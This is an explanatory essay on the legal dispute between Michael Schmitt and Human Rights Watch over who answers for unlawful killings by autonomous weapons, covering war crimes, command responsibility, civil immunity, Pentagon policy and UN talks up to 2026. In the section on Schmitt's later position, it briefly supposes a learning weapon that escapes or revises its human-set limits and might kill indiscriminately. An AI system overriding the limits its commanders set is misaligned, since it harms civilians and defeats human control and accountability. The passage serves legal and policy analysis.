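# Michael Schmitt, Human Rights Watch and the accountability gap for autonomous weapons

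## The dispute and the law it turns on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. When civilians are unlawfully shot with a rifle, somebody pulled the trigger. If an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians whom nobody chose as targets, a prosecutor has to consider whether to charge the person who switched it on, the officer who ordered its use or the people who wrote its software, and it is not obvious that any of them is criminally liable.

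Michael N. Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, chaired the International Law Department at the US Naval War College in 2013. That year, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, subtitled "A Reply to the Critics", he argued that humans stay responsible for autonomous weapons because they program them and order them into use. Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher at Human Rights Watch who also taught at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, was the lead author of the organization's opposing report, *Mind the Gap* (2015). *Mind the Gap* concludes that in most cases nobody could be held responsible, and calls this the accountability gap.

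Schmitt and Docherty had already argued in print over the Iraq war. Human Rights Watch published a report in 2003 on civilian casualties during the invasion. Schmitt's *The Conduct of Hostilities during Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) accepted the organisation's account of the facts for the sake of analysis and assessed only whether the acts were lawful. In the same yearbook, PoKempner, Garlasco and Docherty began their response, *Off Target on the Iraq Campaign* (2003), by remarking that "law without facts makes a dull subject". Ten years later Schmitt wrote that the two sides generally found common ground on key issues but had not done so on autonomous weapons.

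In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first major report on autonomous weapons from a non-governmental organisation. Schmitt replied in February 2013. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) then built a longer article, *Out of the Loop*, partly on that reply; Jeffrey Thurnher was a US Army lieutenant colonel in Schmitt's department. In May 2014, as states met in Geneva to discuss the weapons, Human Rights Watch rebutted twelve of its critics' claims in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots*. *Mind the Gap*, published in April 2015, dealt only with accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), published that December, expanded the list to sixteen claims, and its entry on accountability quotes Schmitt's central sentence to rebut it.

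Accountability was only one of the arguments in *Losing Humanity*. Human Rights Watch's main objections were that the weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians well enough, could not weigh civilian harm against military gain, and would feel no compassion. It also argued that there was "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility" for the weapons' unlawful acts, so giving them control over targeting would weaken another protection for civilians. Its press release made the weaker claim that holding the commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible "presents significant challenges", which leaves open the possibility of prosecution. Both claims reflect the worry that if nobody faces punishment, the law deters less and victims get no retributive justice. Schmitt called the question of whom to hold responsible very reasonable, but thought Human Rights Watch's answer was mistaken,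 because a lack of human control over a particular engagement does not mean that no human is responsible for it.

### Crimes, commanders and states

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants and direct their attacks only at military targets. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot direct it at a specific military target, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

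A strike on an arms depot that kills a passer-by may be lawful, so a civilian death does not prove a breach of the law of war. Not every breach is a war crime either, as Schmitt noted in the article on Iraq. Anyone who wants to prosecute a person for a civilian death has to show that the attack broke that law and that the breach was a war crime.

A crime consists of an act and a mental element, the state of mind that makes the act criminal (intent, knowledge or recklessness, depending on the crime). A gunner who makes every reasonable check before shelling a house, then learns that a family was sheltering in it, has killed civilians without the mental element of a war crime. Human Rights Watch uses the phrase "criminal act" for the act alone, without the mental element, which can mislead readers. An autonomous weapon could commit a criminal act in that sense, such as firing on a soldier who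 is surrendering, but it could not commit a crime because it has no intentions. International courts try only human beings, and neither side proposes to put the machine on trial.

A human can incur criminal liability in two main ways. The first is direct responsibility, which covers committing, ordering or planning a crime. An officer who orders a battery to shell a crowded market is directly responsible, even though others fire the guns. The statute of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which Human Rights Watch cites, also covers those who instigate a crime or aid and abet it. Some cases involving autonomous weapons are easy under this doctrine. Both sides accept that a person who deploys such a weapon intending to kill civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle.

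Command responsibility is liability for doing nothing. Take a captain whose soldiers murder prisoners. The captain gave no such order and was somewhere else at the time, but may still be guilty, provided that a prosecutor can prove each element of the doctrine:

- a subordinate committed a crime;
- the superior had effective control over that subordinate;
- the superior knew of the crime, or had reason to know that it was coming or had happened;
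- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish it.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish. A captain whose orders are no longer obeyed lacks it, whatever his rank. Under the Yugoslav tribunal cases that Human Rights Watch relies on, the knowledge requirement is met only if the superior had received information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Reports that the same soldiers had beaten prisoners the week before might be enough. Without such information, a superior is not liable for negligently failing to find things out. Schmitt and, at times, Human Rights Watch use the phrase "knew or should have known", which suggests a lower standard of mere carelessness. The wording of the requirement varies somewhat between treaties and statutes.

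The doctrine of command responsibility was developed for human subordinates, so applying it to an autonomous weapon requires deciding who the subordinate is. Schmitt has in mind the people who program and operate the weapon, while Human Rights Watch mostly treats the weapon itself as the subordinate.

State responsibility is the liability of a country, as distinct from a person, for breaking international law. Human Rights Watch accepts that one could assign it "relatively easily" to the country that used the weapon. This important concession is easy to miss under a title like *Mind the Gap*. The organisation claims a gap only in the accountability of persons, among whom it counts companies as well as human beings.

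Human Rights Watch insists on holding individuals responsible partly because punishing a person deters others and shows victims that somebody wronged them, whereas blaming a whole country can feed the desire for revenge. It also relies on the Fourth Geneva Convention and its Additional Protocol I, the main treaties protecting civilians in war, which oblige states to prosecute the gravest violations. It quotes the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War: "Crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities." One can accept all this and still think that a government's liability provides some accountability for a killing.

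### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt's chief complaint about *Losing Humanity* was that it blurred the distinction between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use to murder a civilian. Schmitt's more useful example is the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. An army could lawfully use it against troops in open desert, but Iraq repeatedly fired it at cities, where its use was plainly unlawful because it could not reliably hit the military targets inside them.

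A weapon is unlawful in itself if, when used as its makers intend, it would cause combatants suffering that serves no military purpose, have effects that nobody can control, as a contagious disease would, or be impossible to direct at a specific military target in any of the intended circumstances. On this test, Schmitt argued, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful. An army might send it against a tank formation in remote desert, or a navy might use it on the high seas far from shipping routes, so long as it cannot leave the area. But a weapon meant for city streets would have to be able to tell civilians from soldiers, or it would be unlawful from the start, without any need for a new treaty.

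All this is about whether to ban the weapons, but it also matters for accountability. If the wrong is in how a weapon was used, then someone used it, and a court can ask what that user knew when sending it to that place.

Human Rights Watch replied that armies would not confine autonomous weapons to the desert. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, had also talked about using them against isolated military targets in unpopulated areas, but armed forces used the munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The prediction about autonomous weapons is hard to dismiss, and it is a reason to want a ban. It gives much less support to the claim that there is an accountability gap, because in Schmitt's view an operator who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a town full of them could straightforwardly be prosecuted.

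### Whether both sides mean the same weapon

Schmitt and Thurnher took their definition of an autonomous weapon system from a directive that the US Department of Defense issued in the same month as *Losing Humanity*. Under that definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. This expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override.

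Human Rights Watch classifies weapons by the human's role in the decision to fire. The human may be in the loop (the weapon attacks only on command), on the loop (a person watches and can override it) or out of the loop. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" covers out-of-the-loop weapons and any weapon with too little human supervision to matter. In a footnote, Schmitt treated the three categories as equivalent to three Pentagon terms, which is correct except in one place.

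| Weapon | Pentagon's term | Human Rights Watch's term |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a target the pilot has picked | semi-autonomous | human in the loop |
| A missile-defence system whose operator can step in | human-supervised autonomous | human on the loop |
| A similar system whose operator has no real chance to step in | human-supervised autonomous | fully autonomous |
| A weapon that finds and attacks targets with nobody supervising | fully autonomous | fully autonomous |

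The mismatch arises because the Pentagon's test is what the machine can do by itself, while the other test is how much control a person keeps. Human Rights Watch also tightened its wording, from weapons that fire "without human intervention" in 2012 to weapons without "meaningful human control over individual attacks" by 2016. The words "over individual attacks" matter because a commander who fixes the area and type of target in advance, then lets the weapon operate on its own, has made real decisions but has not controlled any individual attack. Schmitt would point to the same commander as evidence that even a fully autonomous system is "never completely human-free".

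Still, both definitions cover the weapon in the last row, which is the one that matters for accountability, so the dispute is not just about words. The two sides expect that weapon to behave differently. Schmitt expected it to attack only targets that meet preset criteria, inside an area that human operators have set. It might malfunction, as catapults and missiles do, but it would not "go rogue". Human Rights Watch reasons that because such weapons can by definition act autonomously, they could launch an indiscriminate attack that nobody foresaw. They might, but that does not follow from the definition alone. The Phalanx gun on a warship can detect and fire on incoming missiles automatically, according to their speed and altitude, yet it is fairly predictable. How predictable a weapon is depends on its design and on where people use it.

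Neither side could check this against a fielded weapon of the disputed kind. Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and Schmitt said that none had left the drawing board, although supervised defences such as Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome were already in service. Schmitt and Thurnher predicted that the jamming of communications links would help push armed forces towards autonomy, as it since has in Ukraine. Both armies there now fly attack drones whose software can keep track of a target and finish the attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. If the pilot picked the target first, the drone belongs in the first row of the table, with the homing missile.

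## Schmitt's case that commanders and operators remain responsible

Schmitt wrote less than two pages on accountability because he thought the answer was fairly plain. He called it a "false premise" that nobody can be held accountable for an attack that nobody controls. He argued that somebody programmed the weapon beforehand, and that person's choices can be criminal. When Schmitt and Thurnher reused the passage in *Out of the Loop* a few months later, they added that a human must also decide "when to launch it". Most of their case came to depend on that decision.

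The clearest case is a programmer who deliberately programs a weapon to commit a war crime, for example by setting a drone to fire on every vehicle on a road full of refugees. Schmitt considered that person's guilt self-evident. The programmer's commander or civilian supervisor would also be guilty if they knew, or should have known, about this and did nothing to stop the weapon's use, or if they found out only afterwards and did nothing to hold anyone accountable.

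Schmitt thought misuse was much more likely than criminal programming. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants might be lawful in the desert, but an operator who uses it where the two are mixed "has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack". An officer who ordered the attack is also criminally responsible. So is any superior who knew the operation was coming and failed to stop it, or who learned of it later and took no action against the people responsible. Schmitt and Thurnher add in a footnote that the law imposes a duty to investigate possible war crimes.

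In each of these cases the subordinate who commits the crime is a human being, so ordinary command responsibility applies. But these cases are easy because the programmer means harm and the operator uses a weapon obviously unfit for the place. In his sentence about the operator, Schmitt doesn't specify whether the operator has to know of the weapon's defect. *Out of the Loop* confines liability to people who "knowingly use the system" and their superiors, which presumably means people who know what the system is likely to do.

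That restriction comes from a passage about designers that was new in *Out of the Loop*. Some people had suggested that designers of an autonomous weapon could be liable for war crimes that others commit with it. Schmitt and Thurnher call the suggestion "spurious" unless the designers built the system specifically to commit a war crime. This is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on programming. If nobody can adjust a weapon's settings after development, the programmer is one of the designers. A programmer who sets a limit badly but in good faith is then exempt, and only the people who use the weapon can be held responsible.

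### Judgments made before launch

Schmitt chose as his article's epigraph Seneca's remark that a sword is never a killer, only a tool in the killer's hands. An autonomous weapon is harder to see as a tool, because the law of war requires someone to make judgments about each attack. For example, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive depends on how much one thinks the military gain is worth. Schmitt and Thurnher agreed with their critics that machines were unlikely to make such judgments in the foreseeable future. One critic, Markus Wagner, had concluded that armies could hardly ever use the weapons lawfully. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that humans would still make the judgments, but would make them earlier.

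Programmers make some of the judgments, including how the weapon handles doubt about whether a person is a civilian. They could assign numbers to what the sensors detect, so that a figure small enough to be a child lowers the estimated likelihood that the target is a combatant, and a figure firing a gun raises it. They also set the level of doubt at which the weapon does not fire. As a rule of thumb, Schmitt and Thurnher say the weapon should not attack if a reasonable human with the same information would hold back. They admit that such software would be very hard to write, and that no single level of doubt suits every place, since an attacker may tolerate more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area.

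On this account the machine compares sensor readings with limits that a human has set, and never applies the law itself. When a reading exceeds a limit, the machine breaks off the attack or asks an operator for guidance. Schmitt and Thurnher liken the limits to rules of engagement, an army's orders on when its soldiers may fire, which are often stricter than the law. They expected armed forces to set strict limits for autonomous weapons, if only because no human would be in the loop.

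The decisive moment comes when a commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander has to understand its range and blast radius, and also the values in its software, and then judge whether a weapon with those values will perform lawfully in that place. Ideally the commander could turn the values up or down to suit the circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher would judge the order by whether it was reasonable, and they list questions that bear on this:

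- How many of the variables in the battlespace could the weapon evaluate, and how accurately?
- How static or changeable was the environment?
- Did the programmed limits on civilian harm, and the programmed precautions, suit that environment?
- How much doubt was there, and did the settings allow for it?

They single out time as particularly critical. When humans operate a weapon, they can sometimes keep judging whether a strike is lawful until the moment of impact. Most autonomous weapons would act on settings fixed at launch, or at the last point when an operator could adjust them remotely. The more time has passed since then, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally was to use the weapon. Suppose analysts have watched a road for a month and seen only military traffic after dark. It might be reasonable to use a weapon programmed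 on that basis tonight, but not in three weeks, when displaced families may have started using the road. Underwater, or where the enemy is jamming communications, commanders should assume that they will not be able to exercise judgment after launch.

This is the best part of the case because it gives a court a definite decision to examine, made by an identifiable person at a known time. It also counts against sending out weapons to hunt unsupervised for weeks. But the theory is demanding for commanders, since a colonel with no real grasp of the values in the software cannot make the judgment it depends on. The exemption for designers would seem to protect the makers even if they described those values badly.

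Schmitt and Thurnher write that humans will go on making these judgments "absent dramatic improvements in artificial intelligence". *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when and what to strike, and proposes treating it as a weapon system in its own right. A commander's order settles less in advance as an army leaves more of those choices to software.

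### The Pentagon's directive

Schmitt cited Directive 3000.09, the 2012 Department of Defense policy from which he had taken his definition of an autonomous weapon, as evidence that the United States accepts this view. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. Schmitt inferred that the United States accepts that it may hold these people accountable for their decisions. The inference is fair but does not establish much, because the provision sets out a duty to take care without providing for prosecution or punishment.

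Another part of the directive, which Schmitt quoted for a different purpose, supports his case better. It requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand the capabilities and limitations of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. An officer with that training would find it hard to claim in court that nobody had explained the weapon's limitations.

The Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. The new version keeps the sentence on appropriate care but replaces "must" with "will", and an official news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), confirmed that the requirement remained. It also adds a set of ethical principles for AI. Under one of them, the department's personnel are to exercise judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how the department develops,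 deploys and uses AI. This principle is closer to Schmitt's thesis than the sentence he quoted. It is also broader because it covers development, but it attaches no offence or penalty, so it does not make careless design a war crime.

The 2023 rules also fit the argument about time. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The 2012 wording that Schmitt and Thurnher reproduced included the time limit but not the geographic one.

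The directive may have changed again since then. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS reports that the memorandum set a 90-day deadline and required yearly reviews afterward. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Schmitt's case does not depend on the outcome, because he based it on the law of war crimes, which the Pentagon cannot rewrite, and cited the directive only in support.

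### Recklessness and mere carelessness

In the conclusion to *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher write that "humans will always be accountable for the employment of autonomous weapon systems". Three sentences later they make a narrower claim, that "recklessness or criminal misuse" will bring accountability through the existing mechanisms for war crimes.

Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, so a commander who carelessly fails to notice the risk is not reckless. A major might misread the manual and send a weapon with settings for open battle over a market town. The order would be plainly unreasonable by the questions Schmitt and Thurnher themselves ask. But if the major honestly believed the settings were right, it would be neither reckless nor criminal misuse, and their promise of accountability would not cover it. They could reply that an army can discipline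 the major under its own rules, but their section on accountability is about war crimes.

If a commander's order was reasonable and the weapon kills civilians anyway, the commander is not guilty under this theory. Schmitt would presumably say that nobody deserves punishment for such deaths, just as nobody does when a properly aimed missile loses its guidance. Human Rights Watch reached the opposite conclusion about attacks that nobody foresaw, and the disagreement is largely about the mental element.

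### Schmitt's later position

In late July 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Schmitt (2015) responded the following month in *Regulating autonomous weapons might be smarter than banning them*, published on the legal website Just Security. He found the letter's logic "viscerally appealing" but thought it too early to decide on a ban. He wrote that discussion of accountability had sometimes been "muddled", and he covered the subject in three sentences.

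A commander who launches an autonomous weapon into a particular environment is accountable under international criminal law "for that decision". Developers are accountable if they design systems meant for operations that break the law of war. States are liable if their forces use the weapons unlawfully, a point missing from both 2013 discussions of accountability. The phrase "for that decision" is more careful than the 2013 wording, which referred to responsibility for "the actions of the autonomous weapon system". It makes the commander answerable for the choice to launch, not for everything the weapon then does, as the theory of earlier judgment had already implied. Schmitt added that if an available autonomous weapon would reduce harm to civilians, the law requires the commander to use it.

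Schmitt applied the point about time to distance as well. Proportionality depends partly on the military advantage of destroying a target, which can change quickly as a battle progresses. A weapon therefore becomes less reliable the longer it has been out and the further it has travelled, unless its programming allows attacks only where little or no civilian harm is likely.

Schmitt became less confident that autonomous weapons would stay under human control. In 2013 he dismissed the idea of weapons "taking on a life of their own" as a Hollywood invention. The only loss of control he regarded as a real risk was an enemy or a hacker taking over the weapon, in which case there would at least be a human to blame. By 2015 he had asked an expert whether a learning system might eventually find it more efficient to kill all humans than to attack only those who met the preset criteria. The expert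 thought it impossible for the foreseeable future but could not absolutely rule it out as AI improved, and Schmitt wrote that the reply caused him "great pause". He did not make the connection, but this possibility should also count against his theory of accountability, because a commander's judgment about a weapon's settings is worth little if the weapon can revise them after launch.

Schmitt preferred regulation to a ban. States could restrict how the weapons learn, keep them out of cities or control their sale, much as one treaty limits how long landmines stay active without outlawing them. He did not rule out a later ban but doubted that "the States that matter" would sign one.

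None of this changes his position on who is responsible. His post refers to *Losing Humanity* but not to *Mind the Gap*, which Human Rights Watch had published four months earlier. No later reply from him to that report has been found.

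## The case in "Mind the Gap" that nobody would answer

Human Rights Watch begins *Mind the Gap* with its reasons for holding individuals responsible. On deterrence, it relies on Dinah Shelton, a scholar of human rights remedies. She assumes that potential offenders weigh the risks of a crime against its benefits, and adds that offences fall as punishment becomes more certain. The threat of prison will not influence a weapon, and commanders have less reason to hesitate before launching one if they expect no court to convict anyone for what it does.

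"Mind the Gap" also takes its case for retribution from Shelton, who holds that an unlawful killing treats the victim's rights as unimportant. Human Rights Watch values compensation, which can help survivors rebuild their lives, but does not accept it as a substitute for punishment.

"Mind the Gap" then cites states' legal duties. The Geneva Conventions require them to prosecute grave breaches, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, requires them to give an effective remedy to anyone whose rights have been violated. The UN committee that interprets the covenant says that failing to investigate, and where appropriate prosecute, may itself breach the covenant. These duties are real, but a duty to prosecute criminals does not imply that a criminal is responsible for every unlawful death. Human Rights Watch needs a moral premise to reach that claim,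 and it gives one in the paper's conclusion, where it argues that because people would design these machines to kill, "someone should be held legally and morally accountable".

"Mind the Gap" concedes that state responsibility would be relatively easy to assign, but this helps victims less than it might seem. A finding against a state may change its conduct, but victims can rarely enforce the finding themselves. Human Rights Watch cites a 2012 International Court of Justice judgment that states are immune from civil suits in foreign courts, even over serious violations.

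### Criminal law

The machine cannot be guilty, and punishing it would be pointless because it can neither suffer nor learn from punishment. Human Rights Watch considers this a new kind of gap because, until now, a person whom a court could try has always selected and attacked the target.

The human who deployed the weapon might still be directly responsible. Human Rights Watch considers this person first as a commander with a robot soldier, who did not order the particular attack, and then as an operator with a tool, who probably did not foresee it. In both cases, only the decision to deploy can be judged, and Human Rights Watch says this is a crime only if the person deployed the weapon intending to commit one. It applies the same analysis to programmers and manufacturers, who may know even less about the battlefield.

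That standard is narrower than others in the same report. Elsewhere, Human Rights Watch lists launching an attack known to be disproportionate as a grave breach, and acknowledges that knowledge of the weapon's criminal act might be enough to convict. Requiring intent makes the gap look wider than it would be if knowledge were enough.

Even a deliberate crime could be hard to prove. An operator chooses where the weapon searches and a team of programmers has determined what it treats as a target, so both have given it something like orders. If it attacks a market, each can blame the other, and a prosecutor has to show whose instructions led to the attack.

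That leaves command responsibility, with the weapon as the subordinate. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to it.

The first problem is that a machine cannot supply the mental element, so it commits no crime for which its commander could answer. Taken strictly, this means the commander cannot be held responsible, but only because Human Rights Watch treats the machine as the subordinate. Schmitt's subordinates are human, so the problem does not arise for him. Human Rights Watch sets the point aside for the sake of argument and considers what the commander knew.

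A commander could know of a particular unlawful attack beforehand only if the weapon reported its target before firing. If someone could then review and veto the target, a human would be on the loop, and the weapon would fall outside Human Rights Watch's definition. So the prosecution would usually have to show that the commander had reason to know, which requires alarming information. Suppose a ground robot mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle and shoots the farmer. Human Rights Watch asks whether this puts commanders on notice about only that robot or about every robot with the same programming. It also asks whether a failure to recognise a civilian puts them on notice that the weapon may misjudge proportionality too.

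"Mind the Gap" leaves both questions open and concludes that a commander might escape liability, but the first seems to have a fairly natural answer. One soldier's crime is weak evidence of how another will behave, but machines running identical software tend to share their faults, so a single well-documented error should alarm every commander who uses that model.

The third obstacle is that nobody can punish a machine, so the only option is prevention. Speed is one of the main attractions of autonomy, and a weapon that fires faster than people can think may leave no time to stop it. Its designers may also have built it to keep fighting after it loses its communications link. Human Rights Watch adds that judges who know little about software might hesitate to question a commander's claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

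A commander can always prevent an attack by not deploying the weapon. Human Rights Watch admits this in a footnote, but answers that holding the weapon back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. That answer is reasonable until the first warning about the weapon, but a poor excuse afterwards, because a commander who then deploys the same unrepaired model is like a captain who puts soldiers known to beat prisoners back on guard duty.

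The last obstacle, effective control, largely repeats the third, because control means the ability to prevent or punish. A colonel may command a weapon throughout its mission and still not be liable for what it does during an hour when nobody could have called it off.

Together, these obstacles leave a period before anyone is on notice. When a soldier murders civilians and the captain had no reason to expect it, the captain is not liable, but a court can try the soldier. If an autonomous weapon kills the civilians, there is no soldier to try. Human Rights Watch calls the time before notice an "accountability-free period", in which the weapon could commit one criminal act after another before any human had a duty to stop it.

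How long that lasts depends on how quickly the commander learns of the deaths. A drone that transmits video might alert its commander after one strike, whereas a weapon out of contact, in a place where nobody records the dead, could repeat the same error for weeks. The comparison is also with a soldier who commits murder, but a soldier who shoots a civilian after an honest and reasonable mistake would not be guilty of a war crime either.

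### Civil law

A civil suit looks more promising, because the victim's family would not have to prove intent and could argue that an army was careless to use a weapon prone to such errors. Human Rights Watch deals mainly with US law because, it says, American courts are unusually open to plaintiffs and American companies are among the leaders in the technology. If victims could not win there, it reasons, they would probably not win elsewhere. A family living far away would first need money, lawyers and software experts, and the government could respond that the technology was a state secret.

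The larger problem is immunity. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. It has given that consent for many kinds of claim in the Federal Tort Claims Act, but with exceptions, three of which matter here:

- The discretionary function exception covers policy choices, which could include the choice to use an autonomous weapon in a particular environment.
- The combatant activities exception covers military operations in wartime, even if nobody has formally declared war.
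- The foreign country exception covers harm that occurs abroad, even if officials planned the operation in the United States.

Human Rights Watch illustrates the combatant activities exception with *Koohi v. United States*. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Relatives of the dead passengers sued, but the exception protected both the government and the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence weapon. The *Vincennes* had a human crew and a captain who gave the order to fire, so this immunity already protects governments and manufacturers when people choose the target. The case is therefore good evidence that civil suits would not make up for a failure of criminal law, but it doesn't show that autonomy makes those suits any harder to win.

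Contractors have a further defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a helicopter crash that killed a serviceman. A manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications for the equipment, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer did not hide a known danger from the government. Human Rights Watch expects this defence to succeed because it expects armed forces to take a large part in designing autonomous weapons. The defence would not cover a design that officials had merely rubber-stamped, or a product sold to the military off the shelf. That limit could matter if armies buy commercial drones and software, although the combatant activities exception might still protect the seller.

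Even without immunity, the family would still have to prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is a failure to meet the product's own specifications. A court can infer one when a car's brakes fail, because brakes that work as designed do not fail. It cannot infer one from a civilian's death, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked exactly as its makers intended. The death might also have happened because a programmer failed to anticipate the situation. Human Rights Watch adds that courts have generally applied this doctrine to physical faults, and software is not physical.

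The family could instead argue that the whole design was defective. Some courts ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Other courts weigh a product's risks against its benefits. A manufacturer could then count the lives saved among its customer's soldiers as a benefit, and the family would have few comparable weapons to point to as safer alternatives. A court might also decide that the proper defendant was the military that had specified the weapon, and in the United States the military has immunity.

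A government could avoid all this by compensating everyone unlawfully harmed by its autonomous weapons, without asking who was at fault. The United States already compensates people injured by vaccines this way, and some scholars have proposed the same for self-driving cars. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree. It also objects that such schemes exist to make risky but socially valuable products workable, and it does not accept that autonomous weapons have such value. Its main objection is that compensation without a finding of fault assigns no blame and deters little. That is true, but it is a weak reason to deny families the money, and Human Rights Watch acknowledges that compensation would serve an important purpose.

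### From a ban to a treaty with two parts

*Mind the Gap* calls for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, with matching national laws. Human Rights Watch rejects regulation because any permitted use could lead to an unlawful killing for which nobody was liable. Under regulation, monitors would also have to argue over each case, such as whether a village counted as a populated area. A ban would be simpler to enforce and would stigmatise the weapons even among countries that did not join.

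A ban would prevent such killings if states obeyed it, but the accountability argument alone does not show that a ban is necessary. States could instead make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly, or even carelessly. Human Rights Watch discusses civil negligence and no-fault compensation at some length but does not consider a new criminal offence like this.

Docherty returned to the subject ten years later in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which also covers police use of the weapons. The report treats the accountability gap as a violation of the right to a remedy. Docherty no longer lists the machine's inability to commit a crime as an obstacle to command responsibility. The argument now depends on the operator being unable to foresee or prevent the weapon's actions, or to punish the machine. This is better because it depends less on treating the weapon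 as a soldier.

In the 2025 report, Docherty adds that nobody can currently trace the steps by which a deep-learning system reaches a decision. The operator of such a "black box" could not understand why it chose a target or predict a harmful choice, and a family that sued could not get the information it needed. This strengthens the claim that operators would not foresee particular attacks, but it applies less to an operator who knows the system is opaque and sends it into a crowded town anyway.

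Docherty is also wary of shifting liability to programmers and manufacturers. They would have little control over what happened in the field, and commanders might use the weapons in more dangerous situations if they expected someone else to be held responsible.

The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposes has changed as well. It would still prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, along with any that target people. It would regulate the rest, requiring operators to understand how a system works and limiting where, for how long and against what types of target they may use it. These conditions are close to those that Schmitt and Thurnher wanted commanders to consider before launch.

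Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded, put the central claim to governments in March 2026. It said in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) again listed accountability among the concerns the weapons raise.

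### The talks in Geneva

Both statements concerned talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

Governments disagree along much the same lines as Schmitt and Human Rights Watch. Robert in den Bosch, chair of the treaty's expert group, said in a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint that some governments wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps. Russia and the United States were among those that thought existing law was sufficient.

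The expert group, known as the GGE on LAWS, had by then spent two years on a draft. The section on responsibility in its *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about the weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. States must ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and must have effective means of investigating possible violations of the law. They should also train personnel and give them interfaces they can understand.

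Under this wording, people answer for "their decisions", which is close to Schmitt's 2015 view that a commander is accountable for the decision to launch. It creates no new crime and does not identify who would be liable for an attack that nobody decided on or foresaw. An earlier section of the draft may do more to narrow the gap. It prohibits using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It also recommends that states prevent the weapons from significantly changing their own mission settings without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field. If states adopted and enforced those rules, fewer attacks would be unforeseen, and using an unpredictable weapon could itself be a breach.

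The draft was provisional, and the group's members agreed on a final report only in the early hours of September 5, 2026. The December wording therefore shows what states had provisionally accepted at that point, and some of it may not be in the final report. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) said that nearly 130 countries had agreed the final text, and described it as defining the weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but thought it left room for stronger action in November. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the report's references to human judgment and control set no legal standards beyond existing law.

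The convention's review conference that November had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the talks in detail, from the standpoint of someone who wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States pressed for weaker language, and by two o'clock on Saturday morning the proposal was to negotiate an "instrument" of unspecified legal force. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

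By half past three both had gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. Either Russia or the United States can still veto any later move to make it binding.

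## Where the two sides part: the attack nobody foresaw

Human Rights Watch replied to Schmitt's accountability argument in 2014 and 2016, both times quoting the version in *Out of the Loop*.

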